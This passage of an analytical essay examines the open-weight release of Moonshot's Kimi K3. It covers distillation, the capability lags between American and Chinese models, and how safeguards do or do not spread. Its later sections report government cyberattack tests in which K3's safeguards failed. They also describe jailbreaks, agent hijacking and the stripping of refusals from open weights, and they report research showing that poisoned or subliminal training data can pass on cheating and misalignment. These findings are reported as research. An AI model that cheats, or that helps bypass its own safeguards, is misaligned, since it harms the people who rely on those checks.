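Moonshot AI published K3's weights with a licence that lets anyone copy, modify, retrain and sell the model without paying a fee, with conditions for large businesses. A company that sells access to AI models and has had more than $20 million in revenue over any 12 months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. The newsletter Interconnected called this threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3".

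The licence has no rule against training a competing model on K3's answers. Databricks, an American company that hosts Kimi models, does forbid its customers to use the models or their outputs to build or distil a competitor, and may suspend customers it suspects of doing so. A developer that runs its own copy of K3 has no account that could be suspended. It can ask as many questions as its chips can handle, and Moonshot will have no record of them.

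Large developers have less freedom than this suggests. The licence exempts internal use only if K3's outputs and "underlying capabilities" do not reach third parties. An American company that already sells access to its models might therefore need Moonshot's agreement before selling access to a new one that had learned from K3.

Researchers soon began using K3 as a teacher and found that a strong teacher does not guarantee a strong student. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) compared students trained on different teachers' answers to the same prompts. K3 scored highest of the teachers on the test, at 27.0, but its student scored lowest of the students, at 19.7. The best student scored 22.8 and had learned from a mid-ranked teacher. K3's student wrote about as much reasoning as K3 did, but without comparable results.

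Student models can also pick up a teacher's habits. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes training a small Qwen model on 40,000 chemistry solutions from K3. Before training, the Qwen model backtracked in every solution, about 12 times per 1,000 tokens. K3's solutions seldom backtracked, and after training, the Qwen model backtracked in only 13% of its own. K3 may not normally write this way, because the researchers had shown it the correct answers and asked it to be concise.

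*Avoiding What Your Teacher Already Knows* (2026) trained a student model on records of K3 searching for information. The student scored 63.6% after training on 2,200 records and 66.4% after 7,611, a modest gain with overlapping margins of error.

All these students learned from K3's text, which researchers could also have bought from Moonshot. Hinton's method, which the weights make possible, might work better. However, a student that splits text into tokens differently from K3 would need a way to match its probabilities to K3's.

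### Why a release cannot be undone

While Moonshot was the only supplier of K3, it could decide who used the model. Three days after the launch, it stopped accepting new subscribers because it was short of computing capacity (Krywko, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, 2026). Once it released the weights, other companies could supply K3 from their own machines. On the day of the release, Willison found seven providers offering K3 on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. Three days later, the American company Fireworks was offering it to customers of Microsoft's cloud (TechNode, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry*, 2026).

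If Moonshot deleted its files now, those companies would still have their copies. The model fits on a two-terabyte drive, and someone with a one-gigabit connection could send it in about three and a half hours. The licence has no termination clause. If a court or government ordered people to delete their copies, it would have to find those copies to enforce the order.

A ban on using the model could still have a large effect. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reported in July that President Trump was threatening to block American access to Chinese models. Cloud companies and large businesses would probably comply, and K3 needs so much hardware that few people could run it secretly. A small model would be much harder to suppress, because it can run on an ordinary computer.

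Moonshot also cannot repair copies it doesn't control. If it finds a dangerous fault in K3, it can publish a corrected version, but each owner of a copy decides whether to install it. People who want to exploit the fault, or who have removed the model's trained refusals, can keep the old version.

### Users and rival developers

A business that wants K3 to write software can use it for that as soon as the model is running. Unlike the Melanesians with their matches, the business can keep using its copy whatever happens to the supplier, but it has learned very little about how to develop such a model.

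A rival developer can use K3's published weights as a starting point, as Moonshot did for the successor it announced in October, K3.1 Pro. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. K3.1 Pro scored 61.2% on Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks, against 55.95% for K3. Moonshot used reinforcement learning in hundreds of subject areas, with its own practice tasks, sandboxes and training software. A rival would have to build or buy these and pay for the computing.

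A rival that wants a larger model or a different design generally has to repeat the initial training, though it can use K3 as a teacher.

However, a strong model may help a developer make the next one. Moonshot AI says that in the last stages of K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's kernel optimisation, which involves rewriting low-level programs to run faster on particular chips. A rival that downloads K3 can use it for the same sort of work. As models take on more of the research, publishing their weights will give rivals more of the ability to build a successor, although rivals will still need chips and data.

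### Borrowing in both directions

American companies were using Moonshot's earlier models before K3 came out. According to Fortune (2026), the coding company Cursor used Kimi to help build its agent Composer 2, and the delivery company DoorDash gives some of its simpler work to Kimi K2.6. Thinking Machines, an American AI developer, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its model Inkling, which it released on July 15, the day before K3's launch. This was distillation of a Chinese model, but it differs from the alleged campaigns against Claude because Moonshot had published K2.5's weights for others to use.

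Moonshot has also borrowed from American developers. According to vLLM, K3's system of experts extends LatentMoE, a design that Nvidia introduced. Besides accusing Moonshot of copying Claude Fable, the American agencies allege that it distilled OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b.

Developers also use each other's published findings. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 688 billion weights. Its developers chose the number of attention heads, the parts that relate each token to others in the text, partly because of results in an earlier Kimi paper. The report describes the model as part of a government project for "sovereign" AI, so even a project meant to give a country its own AI drew on foreign research.

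Some of this borrowing is very fast. Moonshot released its program for one of K3's main calculations, and an independent programmer, Shikhar Mishra, made it faster on H100 chips. Within a day, vLLM's developers had tested his changes on newer chips and added them to their own software. This was possible partly because everyone involved could read and edit the code. Nobody can read a model's weights in the same way to find the part that makes it good at chemistry.

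### How many people use open Chinese models

Price is one reason to choose K3. Fortune reports that it costs $15 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Claude Fable. Other Chinese models cost much less, at $4.40 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4. K3's users presumably think its extra ability is worth paying for.

Reliable figures on how many people use these models are hard to find. Fedasiuk wrote in August that Chinese open models now account for most of the world's AI workloads. He linked to an article from OpenTools, an AI news aggregator, which is weak evidence for so large a claim. A worldwide total would have to include what people do with models on their own machines, which the models' developers have no record of. Download counts don't measure use, because a cloud company can serve millions of people from one download, while an automated system may fetch the same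 files every day. Figures from a service such as OpenRouter cover only the requests that pass through it. A survey asking businesses which models they run, and for how much of their work, would be better evidence.

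## Whether the route predicts the speed

Publishing the weights is the fastest route. Anyone with enough chips could run Kimi K3 as soon as Moonshot released them. Among the other routes, disclosing more did not always lead to faster replication. Outsiders waited 23 months for a model equal to GPT-3, even though OpenAI had published its design and settings. DeepSeek released R1 only about four months after o1, despite OpenAI withholding o1's details. By then more developers had the necessary chips, staff and earlier methods, which seems to have mattered more than how much OpenAI disclosed.

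Most followers also use several routes at once. To predict what would happen if one route closed, we need to know how much a follower depends on it.

### A model with two rates

Suppose a leader demonstrates a new capability, and a follower tries both to copy it and to work it out alone. Copying here includes distillation, hiring the leader's staff and reading its papers. Let c be the monthly rate at which copying succeeds and i the rate at which the follower's own research does. If both rates are constant and the two efforts are independent, the probability that the follower still lacks the capability after t months is

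e^(−(c + i)t)

and its expected lag is

1 / (c + i)

The table compares two followers with the same expected lag. The copier depends mainly on the leader, and the inventor depends mainly on its own research.

| | Copier | Inventor |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of invention, i | 1/12 per month | 1/5 per month |
| Rate of copying, c | 1/6 per month | 1/20 per month |
| Expected lag | 4 months | 4 months |
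| Chance that copying succeeds first | 67% | 20% |
| Expected lag if copying becomes half as fast | 6 months | 4.4 months |
| Expected lag if copying stops | 12 months | 5 months |

Before acting, a government would see two followers, a copier and an inventor, each about four months behind. If it then stopped all copying, it would delay the copier by eight months and the inventor by only one.

Real rates change over time. Because large models take time to train, as Epoch AI points out, a follower's chance of copying one is close to zero for the first few months, however much it knows. Its chance of inventing the same thing independently usually rises as chips get cheaper and earlier research accumulates.

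Copying and invention are not independent either. CNAS argued that distillation makes a follower's own reinforcement learning more productive. If so, a ban on copying would also slow the follower's invention. If the copier's rate of invention fell by a quarter, its lag would be 16 months instead of 12. But a follower that can no longer copy may spend more on research. If that raised the copier's rate of invention by half, its lag would be eight months.

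A country's lag also depends on how many of its companies are trying to catch up. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American developers with a changing group of dozens in China. As with the rival inventors described earlier, the average wait for the first success shrinks as more companies try. If ten companies would each take 40 months on average, their country's expected lag would be four months. A short national lag can therefore come from many slow attempts or a few fast ones.

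### The measured lags

The most widely used measurements come from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which puts models and tests on one scale. The index rests on item response theory, a method from educational testing, which scaling01 explains. A model's expected score on a test is roughly

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and *a* measures how sharply the test separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates these numbers together from many models' results, so it can compare models that were not run on exactly the same tests.

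Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the frontier was American and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In October 2025, it put the best open-weight models three months behind the best models overall. For January to May 2026, it put the average gap at four months, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the gap as slightly wider than before.

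Lags in particular skills can be longer. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, compared open and closed models on 70 narrow cybersecurity tests. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the best open models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier, and that the gap was somewhat longer on extended simulated attacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists newer results for cybersecurity and for a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

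| Comparison | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese behind American models, overall | 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months on average |
| Open-weight behind closed models, overall | October 2025 | 3 months, or about 7 points |
| Open-weight behind closed models, overall | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 8 points |
| Open-weight behind closed models, UK cybersecurity tests | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
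| Open-weight behind closed models, UK cybersecurity tests | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Open-weight behind closed models, Epoch AI's cybersecurity index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Open-weight behind closed models, furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |

The two sets of cybersecurity figures come from different tests, so they do not show that the gap grew between July and October. The average lag for Chinese models is long partly because it includes 2023, when they were much further behind.

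All these lags are backward-looking, meaning they measure how long ago the leaders had the capability that the follower has now. A forward-looking lag measures how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier, and it will be longer if the follower is improving more slowly. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but offered it only to selected partners. In July, scaling01 expected Chinese models to match it around March 2027. That would be a forward-looking lag of 11 months, when the backward-looking lag was about five months.

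Luck can also bias the figures. *How far behind are open models?* points out that the first model to pass a given score has often been a little lucky. If testers run more closed models than open ones, a closed model is more likely to get a lucky early result, which makes open models seem further behind than they are.

### Kimi K3 and the latest models

Some observers thought Kimi K3 had ended the American lead. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared the day after the launch. Fedasiuk wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional view that China was six to eight months behind, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*.

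The size of the gap depends heavily on the test. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which gives 58% of its weight to agents and short programming problems, scaling01 found a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months. On Epoch AI's index, the same method gave 4.4 to 5.3 months.

K3's abilities were also very uneven. The Decoder reported that K3 ranked first in a contest where people judge the code for web pages, with a rating of 1,679 against 1,631 for Claude Fable 5. But K3 scored only about 39% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of expert mathematics on which some American models scored close to 90%. The blogger thezvi noted in *On Kimi K3* that K3's preliminary overall score was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line.

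scaling01 calculated that score as 155.5, against 160 for Claude Fable 5. SCSP later gave 158 for K3 and 163 for Fable 5. Epoch AI revises its scores as results come in, so scores from different dates are not strictly comparable, but the gap is about five points on either set of figures. Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, five points is about four months of progress.

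The frontier has since risen to 174, the record score that Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11, 2026 gave Claude Fable 5.2. About a week later, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Fable 5.2 is 16 points ahead of SCSP's figure for K3, or nearly 14 months at 14 points a year. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored about 158, roughly the same as K3, when it came out in April, less than seven months before Fable 5.2. The frontier rose faster than its old trend, so the old rate no longer converts points to months accurately. Moonshot has also released a newer model, K3.1 Pro, which may have closed some of the gap.

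China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3%, the lowest on record. This is hard to compare with a lag in months, because the last 3% might take a year on a test that most good models nearly pass.

Release dates add another source of error. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview by February 24, six weeks before the company announced it. scaling01 suspected that American developers were holding back their best models because of legal uncertainty. If so, K3 would look closer to the frontier than it was.

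### Why lags cannot separate the routes

SCSP's report argues that distillation threatens the American lead, but it concedes that test scores alone cannot separate Chinese companies' own progress from what they gained by distillation. A similar problem arises in the two-rate model, where the copier and the inventor each have a 39% chance of catching up within two months and a 78% chance within six. Because their lags have the same distribution, we could not tell them apart even with a thousand more observations of those lags.

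The speed of improvement is no better as evidence. scaling01 noticed that Chinese developers began to improve faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index from about August to October 2025, and considered whether large-scale distillation began then. But catching up may be easier than leading, because the leaders have shown which direction to take. The index also covers skills that are easy to train for, and scaling01, who had picked out the two Chinese developers that were improving fastest, also had a low opinion of the estimate.

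K3 was strongest in programming, one of the skills that Moonshot allegedly copied from Claude. But Interconnects AI had expected open models to stay close in programming for other reasons. There is a lot of public code, and developers can check programs automatically. This explanation is incomplete, because developers can check many mathematical answers automatically too, but it is enough to stop us from treating K3's strengths as proof of distillation.

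Copied and home-grown capability can also be hard to tell apart. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, count smuggled chips as a source of "US-derived" capability, along with distillation, espionage and practice tasks bought for reinforcement learning. But a developer can use smuggled chips for original research. In the two-rate model the chips would raise i, and a ban on distillation would not affect them.

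Evidence of contact between developers can show some of what test scores can't. The Reuters review of Chinese papers and company documents, carried by AsiaOne, shows that developers used American models' answers. It doesn't show how many months those answers saved.

### The shape of the curve

Another possible test looks at how many developers have a capability over time. Let F be the fraction that have it. If each of the others invents it at the constant rate i, then F grows at the rate

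i(1 − F)

The number of developers gaining the capability in each period is highest at the start, when most still lack it, and then falls. The total therefore rises fast and then levels off.

If developers can only learn from others that already have the capability, F grows at the rate

cF(1 − F)

Growth is slow at first because there is hardly anyone to learn from. It is fastest when half the developers have the capability, and slows again as the rest run out. This makes an S-shaped curve. In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass combined the two processes in a model of how new products spread:

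(i + cF)(1 − F)

This curve is S-shaped only if c is larger than i. Fitting it to data can in principle give an estimate of each rate, but a list of lags behind a single leader cannot.

Differences in readiness can produce the same S-shape without contact. Suppose each of 20 developers reaches the capability once it can afford enough compute. A few rich developers get there early, most get there at around the same time, and a few are very late. The table compares this with the other two cases. It assumes a rate of 0.1 a month for invention and 0.4 for contact, and an average readiness date 7.4 months after the first success, with a standard deviation of 4.2 months.

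| Months after the first success | Steady invention | Spread by contact | Differing readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| 9 | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| 12 | 14 | 17 | 17 |
| 15 | 16 | 19 | 19 |

Contact between developers and differences in their readiness produce the same curve when rounded to the nearest whole developer. An investigator who saw only that curve would have no reason to prefer one explanation over the other.

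The test can also mistake copying for independent invention. When a company publishes a paper or sells access to a model, every rival can learn from it at once, without waiting for other followers to succeed. Each rival then has a roughly constant chance of copying it, so the curve looks like steady invention. Much of the copying in AI probably works this way. With only one or two dozen serious developers, a few chance delays could also change the curve's shape.

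A better test would also account for each developer's compute, staff and contact with the leader. If companies with similar compute and staff adopt a method sooner when they have more contact, contact probably helps. If compute predicts the order of adoption and contact adds nothing to the prediction, differences in readiness are the better explanation.

### Whether latecomers overtake

Sahlins expected latecomers to skip stages, and Service argued that they may then take the lead. Under Service's law of evolutionary potential, the more specialised and better adapted a form is at one stage, the less likely it is to produce the next. A leading society has money, skills and institutions tied up in its present way of doing things, while a latecomer can adopt the leader's achievements without those commitments. Service drew on the economist Thorstein Veblen, who had argued in 1915 that Britain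 was at a disadvantage because it had industrialised first. Its small railway wagons were out of date, but larger ones would have required new track and stations, while Germany could start with newer equipment.

To test the law, we need a way to rank overall level. Abrutyn, in *The Nuts and Bolts of Evolution, IV*, explains that Sahlins and Service offered two measures for societies: how much energy a society captures and how closely integrated it is. Epoch AI's index can serve as a similar measure for AI, since it combines many kinds of test.

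By that index, Chinese latecomers have come much closer to the frontier but have not led. Epoch AI's count up to the end of 2025 included no Chinese model at the frontier, scaling01 projected no crossover in July 2026, and American models held the record in November.

The arrival of reasoning models is a stronger test, because it was the closest thing to a new stage. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since they appeared, compared with six points a year for non-reasoning models. OpenAI, which had led with GPT-4, made the change itself, and DeepSeek and Moonshot followed, whereas Service's law predicts that a less committed company would change while the leader kept to the old approach. scaling01 sees a possible second acceleration in November 2025 and traces it to Claude Opus 4.5 from Anthropic, which was not a latecomer abroad either.

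Some evidence supports the law. Among released models, the lead on the index passed from Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, and Anthropic had it by November. This shows that leaders in AI can lose their place. But these companies all had enormous amounts of compute, and it's hard to argue that each new leader was less committed to existing methods than the last.

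Epoch AI also describes something close to Service's mechanism. A company with little compute has to try risky ideas that might save a lot of it, while a failed full-scale experiment costs a leader so much that it may prefer proven methods. Chinese developers' work on cheaper models fits this description, and so does K3's lead in code for web pages, although Sahlins would have called a lead in one skill specific evolution.

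The law has no deadline, so it could still turn out to be right. But it may fit AI badly, because leading developers are less tied to their equipment than Victorian railways were. A data centre built to train one kind of language model can usually train another. The law would clearly succeed if a latecomer were the first to develop a new approach to training, the leaders were slow to adopt it because of what they had already built, and it kept the latecomer ahead for a year or so.

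### Compute as the limit on catching up

Epoch AI thinks latecomers mainly lack compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI argues that a shortcut can narrow this gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. A new method that makes everyone's training twice as efficient would leave a tenfold gap unchanged.

Borrowed methods often don't meet this condition, because the leaders can borrow them too. Some even favour the leaders. The Transformer, the design behind most current language models, saves more compute in larger training runs. Distillation helps followers more than leaders, but Epoch AI thinks it doesn't help enough to close a tenfold gap.

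A rough calculation shows what this would mean for the lag. Suppose that effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more chips, grows tenfold a year for both sides. If the leader has G times as much as the follower, and distillation multiplies the follower's by s, the lag in months is

12 × log₁₀(G / s)

With a tenfold compute gap and no distillation, the follower is 12 months behind. If distillation triples the follower's effective compute, the lag falls to about six months, and a fivefold increase cuts it to under four. The follower stays behind in each case because distillation moves it forward once and does not make it grow faster. Compute could therefore decide who leads even if distillation halves the follower's lag.

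However, the compute used in a model's final training run is a poor guide to its quality. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and makes a speculative estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4. Kimi came out four months later and scored only about two points lower, with less than a hundredth of the compute. Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, and Epoch AI's argument concerns companies' total compute, including experiments. Even so, a company can waste a large advantage in compute.

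The gap in compute could also change. Axios reported that Chinese companies had obtained restricted Nvidia chips through large smuggling networks, and argued that China had shown it could close a gap quickly even if American companies pulled ahead again. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, and Chinese factories may eventually make better chips. Epoch AI accepts all this, but in April it thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years. It quoted Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, as saying that the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening.

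In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much compute as China. He expects this advantage to matter more as AI improves, because a country with more compute can run more AI researchers and experiments at the same time. He considers the objection that China might pool its chips while American companies could not. If three American companies split their country's compute equally, each would have only three times as much as a single Chinese project that used all of China's.

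Compute also limits followers less on narrow skills, where Epoch AI expects distillation to save much more of it. A follower could therefore stay months behind overall and still match the leader in one dangerous skill, so a regulator worried about that skill would need to measure it separately.

### Natural experiments

To separate the routes, we need events that change one and leave the others mostly unchanged, such as a company losing access to a particular teacher model. If Alibaba lost access to Claude after the campaign that Anthropic alleges, researchers could compare Alibaba's progress before and after the loss, both in skills it had allegedly copied and in skills it had not.

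Suppose that after Alibaba lost access to Claude, its lag in long programming tasks grew from four months to seven, while its lag in translation grew from four to five. The extra two months in programming would be an estimate of how much access to Claude had shortened the lag. The true effect might be larger, because Alibaba could keep using the answers it had already collected or switch to another teacher model.

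Researchers could also compare models that developers sell with models they announce but withhold. From April 7 until Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, for example, other developers knew roughly what Mythos Preview could do, but most could not send it questions. If rivals consistently take longer to match withheld models, distillation is probably saving them time on the models they can buy access to. Researchers would have to allow for developers tending to withhold their most capable models, which are harder to match anyway.

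Export controls could show how much compute matters. A sudden change in the supply of chips affects a developer's research and training, but the developer can still collect a rival's answers over the internet. If the lag barely changed over the following year or two, compute would matter less than Epoch AI believes.

A slowdown by American companies would be the most informative test. According to tilmanr and Schaeffer, the important question is what would happen to the gap in that case. A follower that depended on copying would slow down as it caught up, because it would have less left to copy, while one that depended on its own research would keep going and take the lead.

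## How safeguards spread

A developer can match a rival's model within months without adopting any of its safeguards. Many safeguards are outside the model's weights, so they cannot spread by some of the routes that capabilities do.

Some safeguards are behaviours that a developer trains into the model, such as refusing to help with a cyberattack. Others are systems around a hosted model, which people can reach only through computers that the developer or its partners run. These systems include filters that block dangerous questions and answers, monitoring for suspicious use, and checks on who holds an account. Developers also have company rules, such as which tests a model must pass before release and who may block a release.

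| Safeguard | What a published method passes on | What distillation passes on | What open weights pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviour | Instructions for training it | Refusals, if the student's developer keeps them in the data | The behaviour itself |
| Systems around a hosted model | A design that others can build | Nothing | Nothing |
| Company rules | The text of the rules | Nothing | Only the licence terms |

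Trained refusals are copied along with a model's weights, but anyone who has the weights can weaken the refusals by training the model further. Filters and monitoring stay on the developer's own computers, though other companies can build similar ones if they know the design. In January 2026, for example, Anthropic described new filters that roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses.

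A model's filters also limit what others can copy from it through distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's outputs. A rival that distils Claude doesn't get Claude's filters, but its training data won't include the answers they block.

### Safeguards in open models

On July 23, 2026, four days before Moonshot released K3's weights, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published the results of a joint test of the model's hacking skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks in the test.

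One test used 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. K3 scored 32% and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, while the best models reached it on an average of 20 flaws. The other test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network. K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts.

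These figures compare capabilities alone, because the agencies had switched off the safeguard systems around the American models to measure the most those models could do. The public versions have these systems switched on, so a criminal would be choosing between a weaker model that helps and a stronger one that may not. The two best closed models finished the network attack in six and seven attempts out of ten. For the better of them to be no more useful than K3, its safeguards would have to stop about 86% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, cutting its success rate from 70% to K3's rate of about 10%. This is a rough estimate, because K3's rate rests on a single success.

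CAISI has also tested safeguards directly, with mixed results for GLM-5.2. The model helped develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models did. But CAISI found it potentially more robust than other Chinese open-weight models against jailbreaks and agent hijacking. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, while agent hijacking uses instructions hidden in something an agent reads, such as a web page, to take control of it. CAISI adds that people who run their own copy of the model can get around its safeguards regardless of these results. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* also placed DeepSeek's models behind American ones on security.

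It is hard to say how much of this is due to open weights. K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's models are all Chinese as well as open, and their developers may have put less work into safeguards for reasons unrelated to releasing the weights. Testing an American company's open model against its closed models of similar ability would help separate the two explanations.

Testers also have to be clear about which model configuration and filters they are testing. A cloud provider that hosts K3 can add its own filters, and Anzen Research, which audited K3 independently, warns that some of its refusal figures measure the provider's behaviour as well as the model's. Some of Anzen's other results changed several-fold between two configurations of the same model.

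Governments have often been slow to publish such tests. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. The K3 test took a week from launch to publication. Ten governments, including those of the United States and the United Kingdom, now share their evaluation methods, so testing also spreads through publication and contact.

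### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model trained on another model's output can pick up more from it than the developer intended. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues told a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained another copy of the same model on the lists. That copy then showed a preference for owls, although its training data never mentioned them. They called this subliminal learning.

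*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the preference passed from teacher to student only when both came from the same base model. For example, it did not pass from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. Telling a model to love owls shifts its internal activity, h, by a roughly constant amount, v:

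h′ = h + v

The shift changes the model's favourite animal and, as a side effect, which digits it tends to write. A student that starts from the same weights can imitate those digits by learning a similar shift, which also gives it the preference for owls. In a different model, the shift that best reproduces the digits is unrelated to owls.

Blank and colleagues tested this by removing v from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, and nearly all the effect disappeared. They also tried 16 animals. In one model, adding v did not change the stated preference for four of them, and students did not acquire those four preferences.

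Other researchers doubt that the effect matters much in practice. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights and appeared only when they trained a small correction to the weights, as many people do with large open models. It also depended on the prompt. One student mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers when the conversation opened with the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 13% without them. However, Cloud and colleagues got reliable results from OpenAI's paid training service, and OpenAI does not disclose how it trains models there.

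Dubiński and colleagues showed that a teacher model can pass on more than simple preferences to a student model. They trained a teacher to count letters, had it answer unrelated questions, and trained a student on the answers. In the best version, the student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27% to 60%, compared with the teacher's 95%. In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on number sequences from that teacher did the same on 23.5% of such prompts, and never did so when the name was a man's.

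They also made a teacher cheat at a computer chess game that it could not win honestly. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model. Training on numbers from a teacher that had not been made to cheat did not raise the rate.

Access to the teacher's probabilities made a large difference in one case. The teacher had learned to predict the outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network. The predictions of a student trained on the teacher's probabilities for unrelated words explained 38% of the variation in those outputs, compared with none for a student trained only on the words the teacher chose. Publishing a teacher's weights gives outsiders access to these probabilities.

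A teacher model may pass on a trait even if it only scores the student model's outputs. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) demonstrated this using a language model as the judge and GRPO, the training algorithm behind DeepSeek's R1. However, a trait that passed to one student often failed to pass to another.

Developers usually inspect training data before using it, but inspection can miss problems. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that data can pass a safety screen much like the ones Anthropic uses and still make a small model misaligned. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that poisoned data can survive filtering and can affect a student model from a different family from its teacher, which ordinary subliminal learning cannot do. Defences are also improving. *Defence against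 the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method that found and prevented subliminal learning without making the student worse at its task.

A company that distils a rival's model usually starts from a different base, so it is unlikely to inherit the rival's hidden traits by accident. The risk is greater within one company or among descendants of the same open model. For instance, if one of the nine specialised models that Moonshot distilled into K3 had learned to cheat, K3 might have learned to cheat too, from answers that looked harmless. The effect would probably be weak if Moonshot trained all the weights.

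None of this is a dependable way to spread safeguards. In these experiments, students picked up preferences, skills and bad habits from their teachers, but even the best students fell well short of their teachers. A safeguard that made a model refuse only a quarter of dangerous requests would be of little use.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Developers can also try to keep a model from ever learning dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for knowledge related to biological weapons. They searched every training document for a list of warning terms. If a document contained at least two, they passed it to a small model trained to recognise dangerous biology or, in a stricter version, removed it without further checks. About 92% of documents needed only the word search, and the filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

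O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on the filtered data and some on the full data. The filtered models scored much lower than the others on the dangerous topics but just as well on unrelated tests. They also withstood further training on the missing material, with up to 300 million tokens of text, more than ten times as long as models with earlier kinds of safeguards.

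This safeguard remains in place when the weights are released, because the model has no hidden knowledge for a later owner to recover. The owner would have to supply that knowledge, which is harder than weakening a refusal but not impossible. The 300 million tokens were only about 0.05% of the models' original training data, so the experiment does not show how the models would hold up against a much larger effort. The filtered models could also use dangerous information included in a prompt, and none of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood every attack.

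Filtering also has to happen before the initial training, so Moonshot could not add it to K3 without training the model again. It is probably a poor safeguard against hacking, because finding a flaw in a program takes much of the same knowledge as fixing one. A developer that filtered out that knowledge would have a worse programming model to sell.

Anthropic has worked on a related approach that confines dangerous knowledge to particular weights, so that the developer can remove them after training. If this works in large models, a company could keep the full version for trusted biologists and publish the version without those weights.

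### Training methods and written principles

Some safeguards have spread quickly through research papers. In 2017 researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind jointly published the modern form of training from human feedback. People compare two of a model's attempts, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which they will prefer. It gives each attempt a score, r, and the predicted chance that people will prefer A to B is

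1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores one point higher than B, the chance is about 73%. The scores then serve as rewards in reinforcement learning.

In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained with human feedback, to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. ChatGPT came out later that year, and other developers soon used the same kind of training. They had a strong commercial reason to do so, regardless of their views on safety.

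It is less clear how written principles spread. DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, described in September 2022, was trained on people's judgments of whether its answers broke particular rules. That December, Anthropic published "constitutional AI", in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of principles. The two projects probably overlapped, and both built on the earlier work with human feedback, so their shared origin explains the similarity at least as well as copying does. In May 2024, OpenAI published its own statement of how its models should behave.

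DeepSeek's case is clearer because its December 2024 report on V3 names constitutional AI as the approach DeepSeek used and cites Anthropic's paper. DeepSeek adopted the method two years after publication but was free to choose different principles, since the method does not determine them.

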